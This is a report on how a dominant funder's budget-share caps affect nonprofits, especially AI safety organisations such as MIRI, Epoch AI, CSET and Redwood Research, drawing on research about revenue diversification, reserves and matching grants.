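What looks like a single funder can also include people who judge grants independently. Moskovitz wrote that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough, because he had disagreed with the results of its grants too often. This second check was a disadvantage for the charities, which now had to satisfy two sets of people to get one grant.

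More funders don't always lead to better decisions, either. One commenter argued that a dominant funder can hold back projects that might damage a whole movement, while a field with many funders may end up supporting whatever the least cautious one likes. The commenter thought FTX's rapid funding had paid for some bad projects and harmed the reputation of people uninvolved in them.

### What research on other nonprofits has found

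Researchers have studied for decades whether nonprofits are better off with several kinds of income. Mark Hager and ChiaKo Hung combined earlier studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*, they described the findings as messy and conflicting, and thought the advantages and disadvantages were about even. The findings conflict partly because "financial health" can mean growth, stable income, savings or survival.

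Individual studies disagree sharply. Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues surveyed 170 organisations for *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa?* (2017). Organisations with four or more types of income were 87 percent less likely to be financially vulnerable than those with only one, after the researchers controlled for organisational characteristics. Those that got up to half of their budgets from international sources were 17 percent less likely to be vulnerable than those with no international money. But these are correlations, and a well-run organisation may find it easier both to attract new kinds of income and to stay solvent.

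*Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* reaches the opposite conclusion, that diversification harmed nonprofits' financial health. Its sample is much larger, covering 11,335 US nonprofits from 2003 to 2020, and its statistical method is based on changes within each organisation over time. These nonprofits work in emergencies, so the result may not apply to a research institute.

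Choi found that diversification made nonprofits' income less volatile in normal times, but that this effect shrank during economic downturns, when they may need it most. The reason could be that several sources of income fall together. *Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* proposes looking for sources that don't move together, instead of just making them equal in size, because extreme losses are more common than one would expect. For example, a charity with five donors may be less safe than it looks if all their wealth is in technology shares.

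An organisation's size could explain some of the apparent benefit of diversification. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket* describes research in which nonprofits that relied mainly on donations had more volatile finances, but size mattered more than diversification.

The biggest problem is that these studies mostly count *types* of income, while a budget-share cap is about the number and size of donors. Researchers often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each source's share. Suppose a charity gets half its income from one foundation and the other half from 1,000 people who give equal amounts. If a study treats all donations as one type, the index is 1² = 1, the highest possible value. If it counts each donor separately, the index is 0.5² + 1,000 × 0.0005², or about 0.25.

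If the foundation's share rises to 90 percent, the index by donor rises to about 0.81, but the index by type is still 1. A study of income types would therefore treat both cases as equally concentrated. This means the research provides little evidence for or against the claim that an organisation is safer with three foundations than with one.

### Does a large grant drive other money away?

Other donors may give less to a charity that already looks well funded, an effect researchers call crowding out. Hager and Hung gave the example of a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop and feels that this is enough support. The visitor then ignores a request for a donation, so the museum makes $15 on the book but loses a $150 gift.

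Most research on crowding out is about government contracts, and some is about sales. Across 295 estimates from 25 studies, commercial income reduced donations slightly. A large foundation grant could have a stronger effect because it comes from another donor with similar aims, or a weaker one because it shows that an expert approves of the charity.

The charity's own behaviour could matter as much as the donors'. Staff who have just received a large grant may spend less time asking others for money, which may have happened at 80,000 Hours in 2017. Wild Animal Initiative's income from other donors fell from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023, the year its $6 million grant began. But FTX had collapsed in late 2022, so the fall may have had nothing to do with the grant. If charities lose other income mainly because they fundraise less, a funder could pay for a fundraiser instead of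 holding back part of its grant.

### The price of having many funders

Every new source of money takes work to find and keep. Nonprofit Quarterly's article notes that skill at raising donations doesn't immediately make an organisation good at writing grant applications or selling things. New income can also come with conditions, or fail to cover the full cost of the work it requires. An organisation with several funders depends less on any one of them, but Hager and Hung left open whether answering to many funders is better than answering to one.

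Wild Animal Initiative's plan to hire someone to approach foundations outside effective altruism gives some idea of what it costs to seek new funders. The charity expected this person to raise at least half of their salary in the first year and four times their salary in the second. If the salary were $100,000, the charity would lose up to $50,000 in the first year and gain $300,000 in the second. That is a good return, but far less than the $2 million a year the charity was losing. The estimate of what the hire would raise is also the charity's own, from a fundraising appeal.

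Concentration can also help an organisation grow. FundraisingBox's *Concentration Instead of Diversification* summarises a study by the consultancy Bridgespan of 297 American nonprofits founded since 1990 that had reached more than $50 million in annual revenue. They had generally grown by concentrating on one or two kinds of income. However, Bridgespan chose organisations that had already succeeded, so its sample would exclude any that relied on one source and went bankrupt when it ended.

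### Reserves, notice and exit funding

A charity can prepare for losing its main funder by holding reserves, even if that funder's share of its budget is high. If the funder provides a fraction *s* of the charity's income and the reserves cover *r* months of spending, the charity can continue unchanged for about *r* / *s* months after the funder leaves, assuming its other income stays the same.

| Share of income lost | With 6 months of reserves | With 12 months of reserves |
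|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 30 months | 60 months |
| 50 percent | 12 months | 24 months |
| 85 percent | 7 months | 14 months |

A charity that gets 85 percent of its money from one funder and has a year of reserves would last slightly longer than one that gets 50 percent and has six months of reserves, if each lost that funder. Six more months of reserves would cost the charity with the $4 million budget $2 million once, while the 50 percent cap in the earlier example cost it $2 million every year.

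Reserves make a charity more secure only if its funder doesn't penalise it for having them. Open Philanthropy's 2017 formula for 80,000 Hours would have cut the charity's grant if its bank balance grew past a certain point. This avoids leaving money idle, but it also limits how much security a grantee can build.

Multi-year grants give charities notice before their funding ends, as Wild Animal Initiative found, but the notice gets shorter as a grant's end date approaches. If Good Ventures had made the same decision in June 2026, the charity's grant would have been about to run out. A funder could avoid this by renewing a three-year grant every year, so that the grantee always had at least two years left.

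Guaranteed exit funding costs the funder nothing extra unless it leaves. Suppose a funder that gives $3 million a year promises that, if it withdraws, it will pay for one more year in full and half of the next, a total of $4.5 million. With a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year, the promise has an expected cost of $450,000 a year, and the charity would still use the money to do its work. Money already in the bank is safer, because a promise requires the charity to trust that the funder will be able to pay, which FTX's grantees could not have counted on.

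An exit guarantee could also ease the pressure to please the funder, if it applied whatever the funder's reason for leaving. Staff who criticised the funder would know they had 18 months to find other support if it left. But they would still want it to renew their grant, and GiveWell concluded in 2013 that a severance agreement wouldn't make GiveWell any more accountable to individual donors.

An endowment would go further. One commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement suggested that Good Ventures give a single large, unconditional sum to an independent group that would make its own grants. Moskovitz had proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold Good Ventures responsible for whatever the group funded. He was willing to reconsider in some years if no other funders could be found. An endowment would be expensive, since one that spends 5 percent a year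 needs $40 million to replace a $2 million annual grant.

Outside judgement may be much easier to get than outside money. Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities, evaluated Wild Animal Initiative in 2025 and has also been one of its larger donors. A funder that provides most of an organisation's income could pay for a review like this every few years and publish the result. It would need to choose reviewers who don't depend on it for most of their income.

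## How do these limits affect AI safety organisations' fundraising?

The clearest case of a budget-share cap in AI safety is Open Philanthropy's October 2017 grant of $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which then worked mostly on the mathematics of making very advanced AI safe. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, staff aimed to fund about half of MIRI's annual budget, so MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere.

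### How MIRI raised the other half

MIRI had given Open Philanthropy a conservative estimate of how much it could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy offered half of that, $1.25 million a year, so the estimate must have been about $2.5 million a year. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the offer depended on MIRI being able to raise the other half from other supporters.

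Open Philanthropy was willing to consider giving MIRI more later, but only if MIRI could use more money than it had estimated, Open Philanthropy's staff thought the extra work valuable enough, and other donors gave enough to keep Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's budget at or below half. A donation to MIRI that winter might therefore lead Open Philanthropy to give more, but donors couldn't count on it.

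MIRI began its appeal in December. It wanted to hire about ten researchers, mostly software engineers, over two years, and expected its budget to grow from $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It set three targets and told donors what each would pay for (MIRI, 2017).

| Target | What MIRI could do |
|---|---|
| $625,000 | Carry out its growth plans in 2018, but not in 2019 |
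| $850,000 | Carry out its growth plans in both years |
| $1.25 million | Add staff about twice as quickly, or pay new researchers more |

If the appeal had failed, MIRI would probably have hired more slowly instead of laying anyone off. Its reserves and the next payment from Open Philanthropy were already enough to cover the planned growth in 2018 and leave about nine months of spending in the bank.

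The appeal raised $2,504,625, twice MIRI's top target, from 358 donors. Almost a third came from one person, Vitalik Buterin, who gave $763,970 in the cryptocurrency Ether. Another $300,000 came from a matching challenge that three other donors organised.

MIRI spent about $3.5 million in 2018, the amount it had planned to spend in 2019, according to MIRI (2018). It used the extra money to run eight workshops for computer scientists and a larger summer internship, and to raise the pay of some staff who had asked for low salaries to save MIRI money.

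Open Philanthropy didn't immediately give more to match this success. Other donors gave MIRI at least $3.5 million in 2017, counting the appeal and a $1.01 million gift in May. If Open Philanthropy had matched them, it would have paid over $2 million more that year. In 2018 it gave the same $1.25 million again, plus $150,000 for a separate programme to retrain people for AI safety work. Half was therefore the most Open Philanthropy would pay, and MIRI's donors couldn't count on it to match their gifts.

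### Did Open Philanthropy keep to half?

In early 2019, Open Philanthropy began setting the size of MIRI's grants by averaging the votes of a committee of its staff and outside advisers. MIRI (2019) announced the first grant set this way, $2,112,500 over two years on top of the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy raised this to $2,652,500 that November, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

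MIRI was also growing quickly. In its appeal that winter, MIRI (2019) put its spending for the year at around $6 million. The table compares Open Philanthropy's payments with MIRI's spending.

| Year | Open Philanthropy paid | MIRI spent | Payment as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.5 million | $1.73 million | 29 percent |
| 2017 | $1.25 million | $2.1 million | 60 percent |
| 2018 | $1.4 million | $3.5 million | 40 percent |
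| 2019 | $2.3 million to $2.9 million | About $6 million | 39 to 48 percent |
| 2020 and 2021, yearly average | $4.4 million | About $7.3 million (forecast) | 60 percent |

The range for 2019 depends on whether Open Philanthropy paid the extra $540,000 that year. The 60 percent figure for 2017 is misleading, because Open Philanthropy paid in October for work that would mostly start in 2018. Open Philanthropy's money was at most 26 percent of what MIRI received in 2017. Over the three years from 2017 to 2019, Open Philanthropy paid between 43 and 47 percent of what MIRI spent, which fits its stated aim fairly well.

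The 2020 grant is harder to reconcile with the limit. It was worth $7.7 million over two years, and with another $1.06 million from the 2019 grant it came to roughly 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budgets, MIRI (2020) reported. But $1.46 million of this was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had started to give through Open Philanthropy. The remaining $7.3 million was almost exactly half of the predicted spending.

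Open Philanthropy may therefore have counted only its main funders' money towards the limit. This could also be a coincidence, because MIRI's 60 percent was a rough figure and Open Philanthropy had planned to let the committee's average vote decide any further grants. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership with Delo, and other funders paid his part of the grant. If Good Ventures paid it, its share would have risen to about 60 percent.

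MIRI's other donors were giving less by December 2019. Its appeal that month raised about $601,000, compared with $947,000 a year earlier and a target of $1 million. Open Philanthropy had reduced its second grant to 80,000 Hours because support from other donors was weak, but its yearly payment to MIRI rose by at least half after the weak appeal.

MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists eight possible reasons for the shortfall. They include the low price of Ether, changes in US tax law, and MIRI's policy of keeping much of its research private, which made it hard for some donors to judge the work. Some supporters might also have thought that MIRI had grown so much that further gifts would achieve less. MIRI didn't suggest that donors were relying on Open Philanthropy to fund it instead, though that last reason is similar. It also noted that one to four large donors strongly affect its total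 each year, so one weak fundraiser isn't good evidence of a general change.

### What organisations disclose now

Few AI safety organisations publish the share of their income that comes from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, comes closest to doing so. Its *Funders* lists the donations of $70,000 or more that it has received since 2022, with amounts for all but one. Coefficient Giving supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million total, or 96 percent. Without the 2026 gifts, which include a very large grant in October, Coefficient Giving's share was still 93 percent.

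These percentages somewhat overstate Epoch AI's dependence, because they leave out smaller donations and paid work for companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paid work makes Epoch AI less dependent on one philanthropist, but it also means taking money from companies it studies. Epoch AI tries to deal with this by asking, before accepting a contract, whether it will have full control over what it publishes.

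FAR.AI, another research group, describes its funding as diverse. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and four other principal supporters but doesn't give the amount each one promised. Coefficient Giving might have promised a fifth of the money or nine-tenths of it, so the list doesn't show how much FAR.AI depends on its largest funder.

Several recent appeals give a budget or a target but not the share of the budget that one large funder covers. They come from MIRI, which says it has moved from technical research towards warning the public and policymakers about superintelligent AI (MIRI, 2025); Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of such AI; Apart Research, which helps people enter the field; Lightcone Infrastructure; and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Their reasons for needing money vary a lot.

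| Organisation | Period | Budget or amount sought | Coefficient Giving's share | Stated reason for the limit or the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2022 to October 2026 | $50.1 million in listed gifts | 96 percent of listed gifts | No limit mentioned |
| FAR.AI | 2025 | Over $30 million promised | Not given | Diverse funding protects its independence |
| MIRI | 2026 | $8 million budget | Not given | Wants two years of reserves |
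| Forethought | 2026 | $4.1 million or $5.1 million budget | Not given | Not a good fit for Good Ventures |
| Lightcone | 2026 | About $2 million needed | Not given; support withdrawn in 2024 | Needs money to keep operating |
| Apart Research | 2025 | $954,800 for 12 months | Not given | Funding stopped growing as expected |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2026 | $400,000 sought | Not given | Expansion and 12 months of reserves |

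None of these organisations reports that Coefficient Giving refused to go above a set share of its budget.

Coefficient Giving gave a different account of such limits in October 2025, saying that many of its top AI safety grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. If a grantee keeps to such a limit, each dollar from another donor can allow it to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving called this an implicit match, and had also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

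In this account, the grantee sets the cap, as GiveWell did in 2013. The reasons for a cap are strongest for policy groups, because a politician may judge a group's advice partly by who funds it. A conservative group therefore benefits from recognisably conservative funders, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European ones. A large grant from Good Ventures could pay for more staff at such a group but still make its work less effective.

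Small donors can't easily find out about these matches. Coefficient Giving invited people who give at least $250,000 a year to ask for advice, but didn't publish a list of which grantees had a limit or how close they were to it. It estimated that it could usually recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Matching alone can't explain this. If each dollar donated to a charity also moves a dollar there from Good Ventures' other grants, the donation is twice as valuable as those grants only if the charity's own work is at least one and a half times as valuable per dollar. Coefficient Giving also sends outside donors to good projects that Good Ventures has turned down, which could explain much of the difference.

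### Why a partial grant may not mean a cap

MIRI's first two large grants from Open Philanthropy both covered only part of its budget, and they show how hard it is to guess a funder's reasons for this. The 2016 grant was small because Open Philanthropy's staff had doubts about MIRI's research and worried that a larger grant would look like a strong endorsement. In 2017, the staff aimed to cover half of the budget, and MIRI cited the usual limit on one funder's share.

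Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI had changed, although the amounts alone might suggest that it had simply relaxed a single policy. A respected machine learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's results very positively, and Open Philanthropy had made enough other AI safety grants that it worried less about endorsing one approach. But staff were still sceptical of MIRI's research overall, so even in 2017 the cap may not have been the only thing limiting the grant.

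Around the end of 2024, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy warned people against guessing why it had declined to fund a project. He wrote that they couldn't tell the reason from the refusal itself, and that most of the explanations he had heard were wrong. Staff might like a project but have other priorities that quarter, or think another funder was better placed to support it. Some groups could achieve more if they got most or all of their money from someone other than Good Ventures.

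"Nothing" is too strong, since a funder presumably turns down bad projects more often than good ones, but the warning is fair for any single case. In the discussion that followed, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone added that the phrase "Open Philanthropy is funding X" had become confusing, because Open Philanthropy's staff might support a grant that Good Ventures didn't want to make. Muehlhauser agreed that people should avoid the phrase.

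Forethought, for example, asked for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It already had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 on a basic budget of $4.1 million for the year. It needed $2.4 million to extend that budget to June 2027, and another $1.5 million to expand. The larger budget would pay for about 16 full-time staff in 2026 instead of 13, and provide more money for fellowships and events.

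Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to donors they knew. Someone asked why Coefficient Giving hadn't filled Forethought's funding gap with Good Ventures' money. The head of Forethought answered that Coefficient Giving was still excited about recommending the group, but that Good Ventures had recently confirmed that Forethought didn't fit its preferences at the moment. The head of Forethought couldn't explain those preferences.

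A gift to a capped organisation can lead its main funder to give more. If Good Ventures doesn't want to support Forethought at all, a gift to Forethought won't bring in any of its money, though the gift still adds its full value unless another donor gives less as a result. Outsiders could easily mistake this situation for a 50 percent cap, because in both cases the funder's own staff like the organisation and it still has to find millions of dollars elsewhere.

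*Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* describes a shortfall with a different cause. Apart Research had planned its growth by assuming that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, but in 2025 it didn't. Apart thought it should have stayed at its mid-2024 size for longer. It also wanted to spend more time with funders in San Francisco and London, because they often had doubts that it could have answered if it had heard them before the decision. Apart needed to convince its funders or shrink, so telling donors that a cap was holding back its grants would have misled them about the problem.

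Apart Research sought $954,800 to cover 12 months. It said that with only $120,000 it could keep a presence in the field and work on automated tools, but would have to cut staff and programmes.

A partial grant counts as capped only if the funder or the grantee says a cap was the reason. MIRI's 2017 grant meets this test, but the Forethought and Apart cases don't. The rule probably misses some real caps, because grantees have little reason to discuss a funder's decisions in public. But counting every partial grant as capped would be much worse, since almost any organisation can describe something it would do with more money.

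One participant in Muehlhauser's discussion argued that a funder as important as Good Ventures should be very open about what it won't support. Someone who learns that nobody will fund a certain kind of work might decide to earn money and donate instead of joining a nonprofit. The same argument applies to a cap on how much of a charity's budget a funder will pay. MIRI could tell its supporters in 2017 exactly why Open Philanthropy wouldn't pay for everything, but Forethought could tell its supporters only that it didn't fit.

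### Organisations with no grant to cap

A budget-share cap doesn't affect an organisation that the funder won't support at all. Lightcone Infrastructure had been in this position since Good Ventures withdrew in 2024. For 2026 it needed about $2 million, mostly for LessWrong and related projects. It expected to shut down and start selling its conference venue if it couldn't secure at least $1.4 million. Donations on its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page reached $1,457,155.

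The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which tried to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, came even closer to closing. CAIP said on the EA Forum that the field's traditional donors had declined to fund it, and that it would have to shut down if it didn't find more money within 30 days. It worried that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make things harder for later advocates. CAIP had no large grant that small donors could help to unlock, and was asking them to replace the large funders entirely.

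Groups in the areas Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, or wasn't fully funding, had far fewer places to apply. One estimate was that they could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. In one round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they seemed to face a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did. Both numbers are guesses, but it would be surprising if losing access to the largest funder didn't make fundraising harder.

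Muehlhauser thought Open Philanthropy could still help, because over the previous year it had moved tens of millions of dollars from other donors to work on catastrophic risks, including to some organisations that Good Ventures had dropped. He acknowledged that these donors turned down most of its recommendations. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still accounted for about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, including for his own AI policy team, and Habryka conceded that the figure might be much lower there. Coefficient Giving has since directed much more money from other donors, so an organisation that Good Ventures rejects now has a better chance of getting money from them.

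### Matching, independence and reserves

An organisation that can't get all its money from its main funder has to give other donors a reason to help. Conditional matching is an obvious way to do this. In December 2025, when MIRI ran its first appeal in six years, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match other donations dollar for dollar until the end of the year, up to $1.6 million. MIRI would receive only as much of the fund's money as other donors gave.

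The amount MIRI received from this match depended on how much other donors gave. By Christmas Eve, they had given only $514,853, so MIRI stood to lose over $1 million of the offer. They gave another $1,287,584 in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on New Year's Eve, and MIRI received the full match. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) thanks donors for rallying to secure it. The match probably helped, but many people wait until the end of December to give anyway.

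MIRI's 2025 appeal raised $3.4 million, its largest total ever. Without the match, the total was $1.8 million, less than the roughly $2.2 million MIRI had raised from other sources in 2017. Both appeals had about 350 donors. More than half of the 2025 donors were new, though they gave only 38 percent of the money. MIRI had evidently kept or rebuilt a base of individual supporters despite running no appeals between 2019 and 2025, but that base hadn't grown along with its budget.

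That winter, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made Lightcone a much weaker matching offer of 12.5 cents for each dollar, up to $325,000. A donor who cared mostly about matching would have preferred MIRI, although Lightcone was in far more danger. In 2019, MIRI had suspected that having fewer matching offers put off some of its supporters.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy used matching to make two of its grantees less dependent on it. *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) announced that for six months Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 that others gave to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, up to $3.5 million each. By 21 December, the Long-Term Future Fund had secured its full match. The EA Infrastructure Fund had secured only $1.3 million, and its staff didn't expect to get the rest before the deadline.

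Organisations can also argue that donations will make them more independent, but this argument is less common in recent appeals than the concern about dependence might suggest. FAR.AI used it to describe money it had already secured. MIRI, Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk mostly told donors what they would do with more money. This makes sense, since a request to help hire a researcher is more attractive than a request to help reduce reliance on the largest donor. But a donor who values independence may learn little from these appeals about where it matters most.

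Many groups turn to the same few alternative funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, has supported MIRI, FAR.AI, Epoch AI and Lightcone. It gave away roughly $35 million in 2025, while Longview directed more than $60 million. These are large sums, but not enough to match Coefficient Giving's funding at every organisation. Epoch AI alone would have needed about $45.6 million more from other donors to reduce Coefficient Giving's share of the gifts Epoch lists to half. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together had given it about $1.2 million. If several organisations replace part of Coefficient Giving's money with Tallinn's, they also all become vulnerable to him changing his mind.

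Larger reserves give an organisation more time to look for other funders. Before 2017, MIRI aimed to hold one year of spending in reserve. It raised this target to a year and a half in 2017 and to two years by 2025. Its 2025 appeal was for the $6 million it needed to meet the two-year target. MIRI expected to have $10 million at the end of the year and to spend about $8 million in 2026, so two years of spending would be about $16 million. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) had a smaller target of 12 months and was raising $400,000 partly to maintain it.

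Reserves can make an appeal less persuasive, because donors may prefer a charity that will run out of money sooner. MIRI acknowledged this in 2017, when it suggested that the year might be a good one for some regular supporters to fund other projects, because its runway was longer. But an organisation that waits to appeal until it is nearly out of money has much less time to recover if the appeal fails, as CAIP's 30-day deadline shows.

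MIRI's 2025 appeal fell $2.6 million short of its target, and its staff expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. These gifts and the appeal came to $16.3 million, which roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz supplied about 61 percent of that total, and MIRI mentioned no requirement that other donors match his gift.

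## When does the dominant funder pay for nearly everything?

Open Philanthropy was paying for nearly everything at some organisations long before Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million with no matching requirement. It was most likely to do this when an organisation was new and had no other donors, when Open Philanthropy's own staff wanted the work to start, when few other funders would pay for it, or when those staff thought the work couldn't wait. Several of these conditions often hold at once.

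A new organisation needs an exception to a strict cap, which would otherwise leave it with nothing. GiveWell made a similar exception in 2015, when it asked Good Ventures to fill the must-fund gaps completely. The fair-share calculation that Karnofsky described in 2021 needs no exception, because Open Philanthropy's fair share is 100 percent if no other donor would consider supporting an organisation. This may be why some grantees got 95 percent of their money from Open Philanthropy.

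### A think tank with one large donor

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that advises policymakers on AI and other new technologies. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the grant was unusually large partly because a new center needs a long commitment. Staff also badly wanted someone to do this work. They thought US national security officials emphasized technological superiority too much and accidents too little, and they considered CSET the best chance they would see for some time to improve the advice those officials got.

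Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing its total support for CSET to $101.9 million. When CSET announced the larger agreement, it called Open Philanthropy its main funder and put its own total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. The only other supporters it named were the Hewlett Foundation, a network of universities and Georgetown itself. According to an early tally, CSET's three outside donors had given more than $57 million. If the total was close to that, Open Philanthropy's first $55 million was about 96 percent of it.

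CSET has since found many more donors. Its *Funding Policy* lists 29 besides Open Philanthropy, grouped by the size of their gifts. Together they gave between about $7.9 million and about $66 million, depending on where each donor falls within its group's range. Open Philanthropy's share of the total would be between 61 and 93 percent, or higher if it has given more since 2021. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor listed above $10 million.

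The exception therefore lasted well beyond CSET's launch. By the August 2021 grant, CSET was more than two years old and had work that other donors could judge. Open Philanthropy staff wrote in 2019 that they would need to reconsider their support if CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, left, but Open Philanthropy increased its support after Dewey Murdick replaced him. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first money was "basically a risk" and that the later money validated the work (*CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*).

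Murdick also thought the funding let researchers choose the most important topics, because they weren't tied to short projects with fixed results. An organisation funded by 20 small project grants may have less freedom than one with a single large, flexible grant, at least until the large grant runs out.

### Organisations that nobody else would start

A funder can become dominant without spending much if nobody else is interested. Open Philanthropy's first grant to the programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, was only $250,000. In 2019 the programme was a side project run by people connected to a Stanford student initiative, and it ran its first cohort of five fellows with no permanent full-time staff. Berger also recalled that a few small grants to groups campaigning for more housing made Open Philanthropy the biggest funder of their movement.

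Berger thinks helping to create a grantee takes far more staff time per dollar at first, but can be worthwhile later because the new organisation can use much more money. He cites the donor Ed Scott, who helped start the Center for Global Development. By 2015 that think tank had its own preferred limit on funding from any one donor, so an organisation that a donor helped create can later be in a position to set a cap. However, one success picked in hindsight doesn't show how often this happens.

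Berger also warned against a "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder's staff think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors. This trap must be easier to fall into when the funder has recruited the founder and pays all the salaries.

### The expansion of 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's AI funding increased dramatically in 2026. In March, Berger had thought it might not, because some teams might put their time into creating organisations that could grow later. The figures cover technical AI safety, security, and training and recruiting people for the field.

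| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for more than $1 billion |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks came in 2026. A commitment can cover several years, so grantees' spending is probably growing more slowly than these totals.

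Three of the largest grants went to organisations that now get nearly all of their money from Coefficient Giving, or very probably do.

| Recipient | Grant | Average per year | Estimated share of the recipient's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | No period given | 100 percent at first |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | More than $35 million | Probably above 70 percent |
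| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | $22.7 million | About 90 percent |

Resolution is the simplest case. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* calls Coefficient Giving its "sole funder to start", so the funder's share is 100 percent whatever the budget. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, leads the group, which uses mathematical theory and automated research to look for stronger reasons to trust advanced AI. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates its founding to June and the grant announcement to July. The group had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. It got $108 million outright and will get another $52 million if it hires well enough and needs the computing power.

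Resolution wants to raise money from a mix of sources once it can show some success. Other donors would have to give it $160 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview together gave or directed only about $95 million to all recipients in 2025. Resolution will also pass on a small part of its grant to other researchers, who will formally have a new funder even though the money still comes from Coefficient Giving.

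Redwood Research studies AI control, or ways to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It has no public budget for the next two years, so Coefficient Giving's share can only be estimated. Redwood's contributions from all donors peaked at $13.9 million a year between 2021 and 2024, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax filings, *Redwood Research Group Inc*. If Redwood now raised that much every year from other donors alone, Coefficient Giving would still provide 35 / (35 + 13.9), or about 72 percent, of its funding. The real share is probably higher.

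The filings also show why one year's income can be a poor basis for a cap. In 2024, Redwood spent $2.9 million and took in only $22,060, drawing on its reserves to cover the difference. Almost any grant that year would have made up more than half of its income.

Epoch AI has published enough to estimate Coefficient Giving's share of its income in several years. The amounts from Coefficient Giving come from Epoch AI's *Our funding*, and the totals come from its *2022 impact report*, *2024 Impact Report* and *2025 impact report* (2026). The totals for 2024 and 2025 include money from organisations it worked with.

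| Year | From Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | Total raised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.96 million | $1.96 million | 100 percent |
| 2024 | $4.13 million | $7 million | 59 percent |
| 2025 | $8.57 million | $10.3 million | 83 percent |

The $22.7 million that Epoch AI listed in October 2026 is almost exactly a third of $68 million, so it is probably the first of three yearly payments. If Epoch AI raises as much from everyone else as it did in 2024 ($2.9 million) or 2025 ($1.7 million), between 89 and 93 percent of its income each year will come from Coefficient Giving.

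Epoch AI began with one funder, and by 2024 it was getting about two-fifths of its money from others. Its main funder then started giving much more, and no other funder could match the increase. An organisation can therefore become more dependent on one funder even if it keeps all its other donors.

### Founders wanted

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in 2026, will probably create more organisations like Resolution. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes it as a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving is using talent scouts, offering a bounty for referrals that lead to a successful founder, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organisations. It is particularly interested in people who work at the leading AI companies.

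There are no budgets yet from which to estimate Coefficient Giving's share, but an organisation that starts this way will usually have no other donors. Coefficient Giving will also have encouraged the founder to start it. The same goes for an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set it up. How much others will contribute isn't public, but the approval came 12 days after the first conversation, which left almost no time to look for another large donor.

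### Is the dependence worth it?

Coefficient Giving is hurrying mainly because transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a huge scale, may arrive within a few years. That possibility weakens the case for a cap, because a cap mostly reduces an organisation's funding early on and protects the organisation later.

Suppose a new research group could use $20 million a year. Without a cap, one funder pays for everything, and the group never finds another donor. With a 50 percent cap, the group has to raise half its income from other donors, so its total income is $10 million in the first year, $15 million in the second and $20 million a year after that.

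| | Total over three years | Total over ten years, if the funder leaves after five |
|---|---|---|
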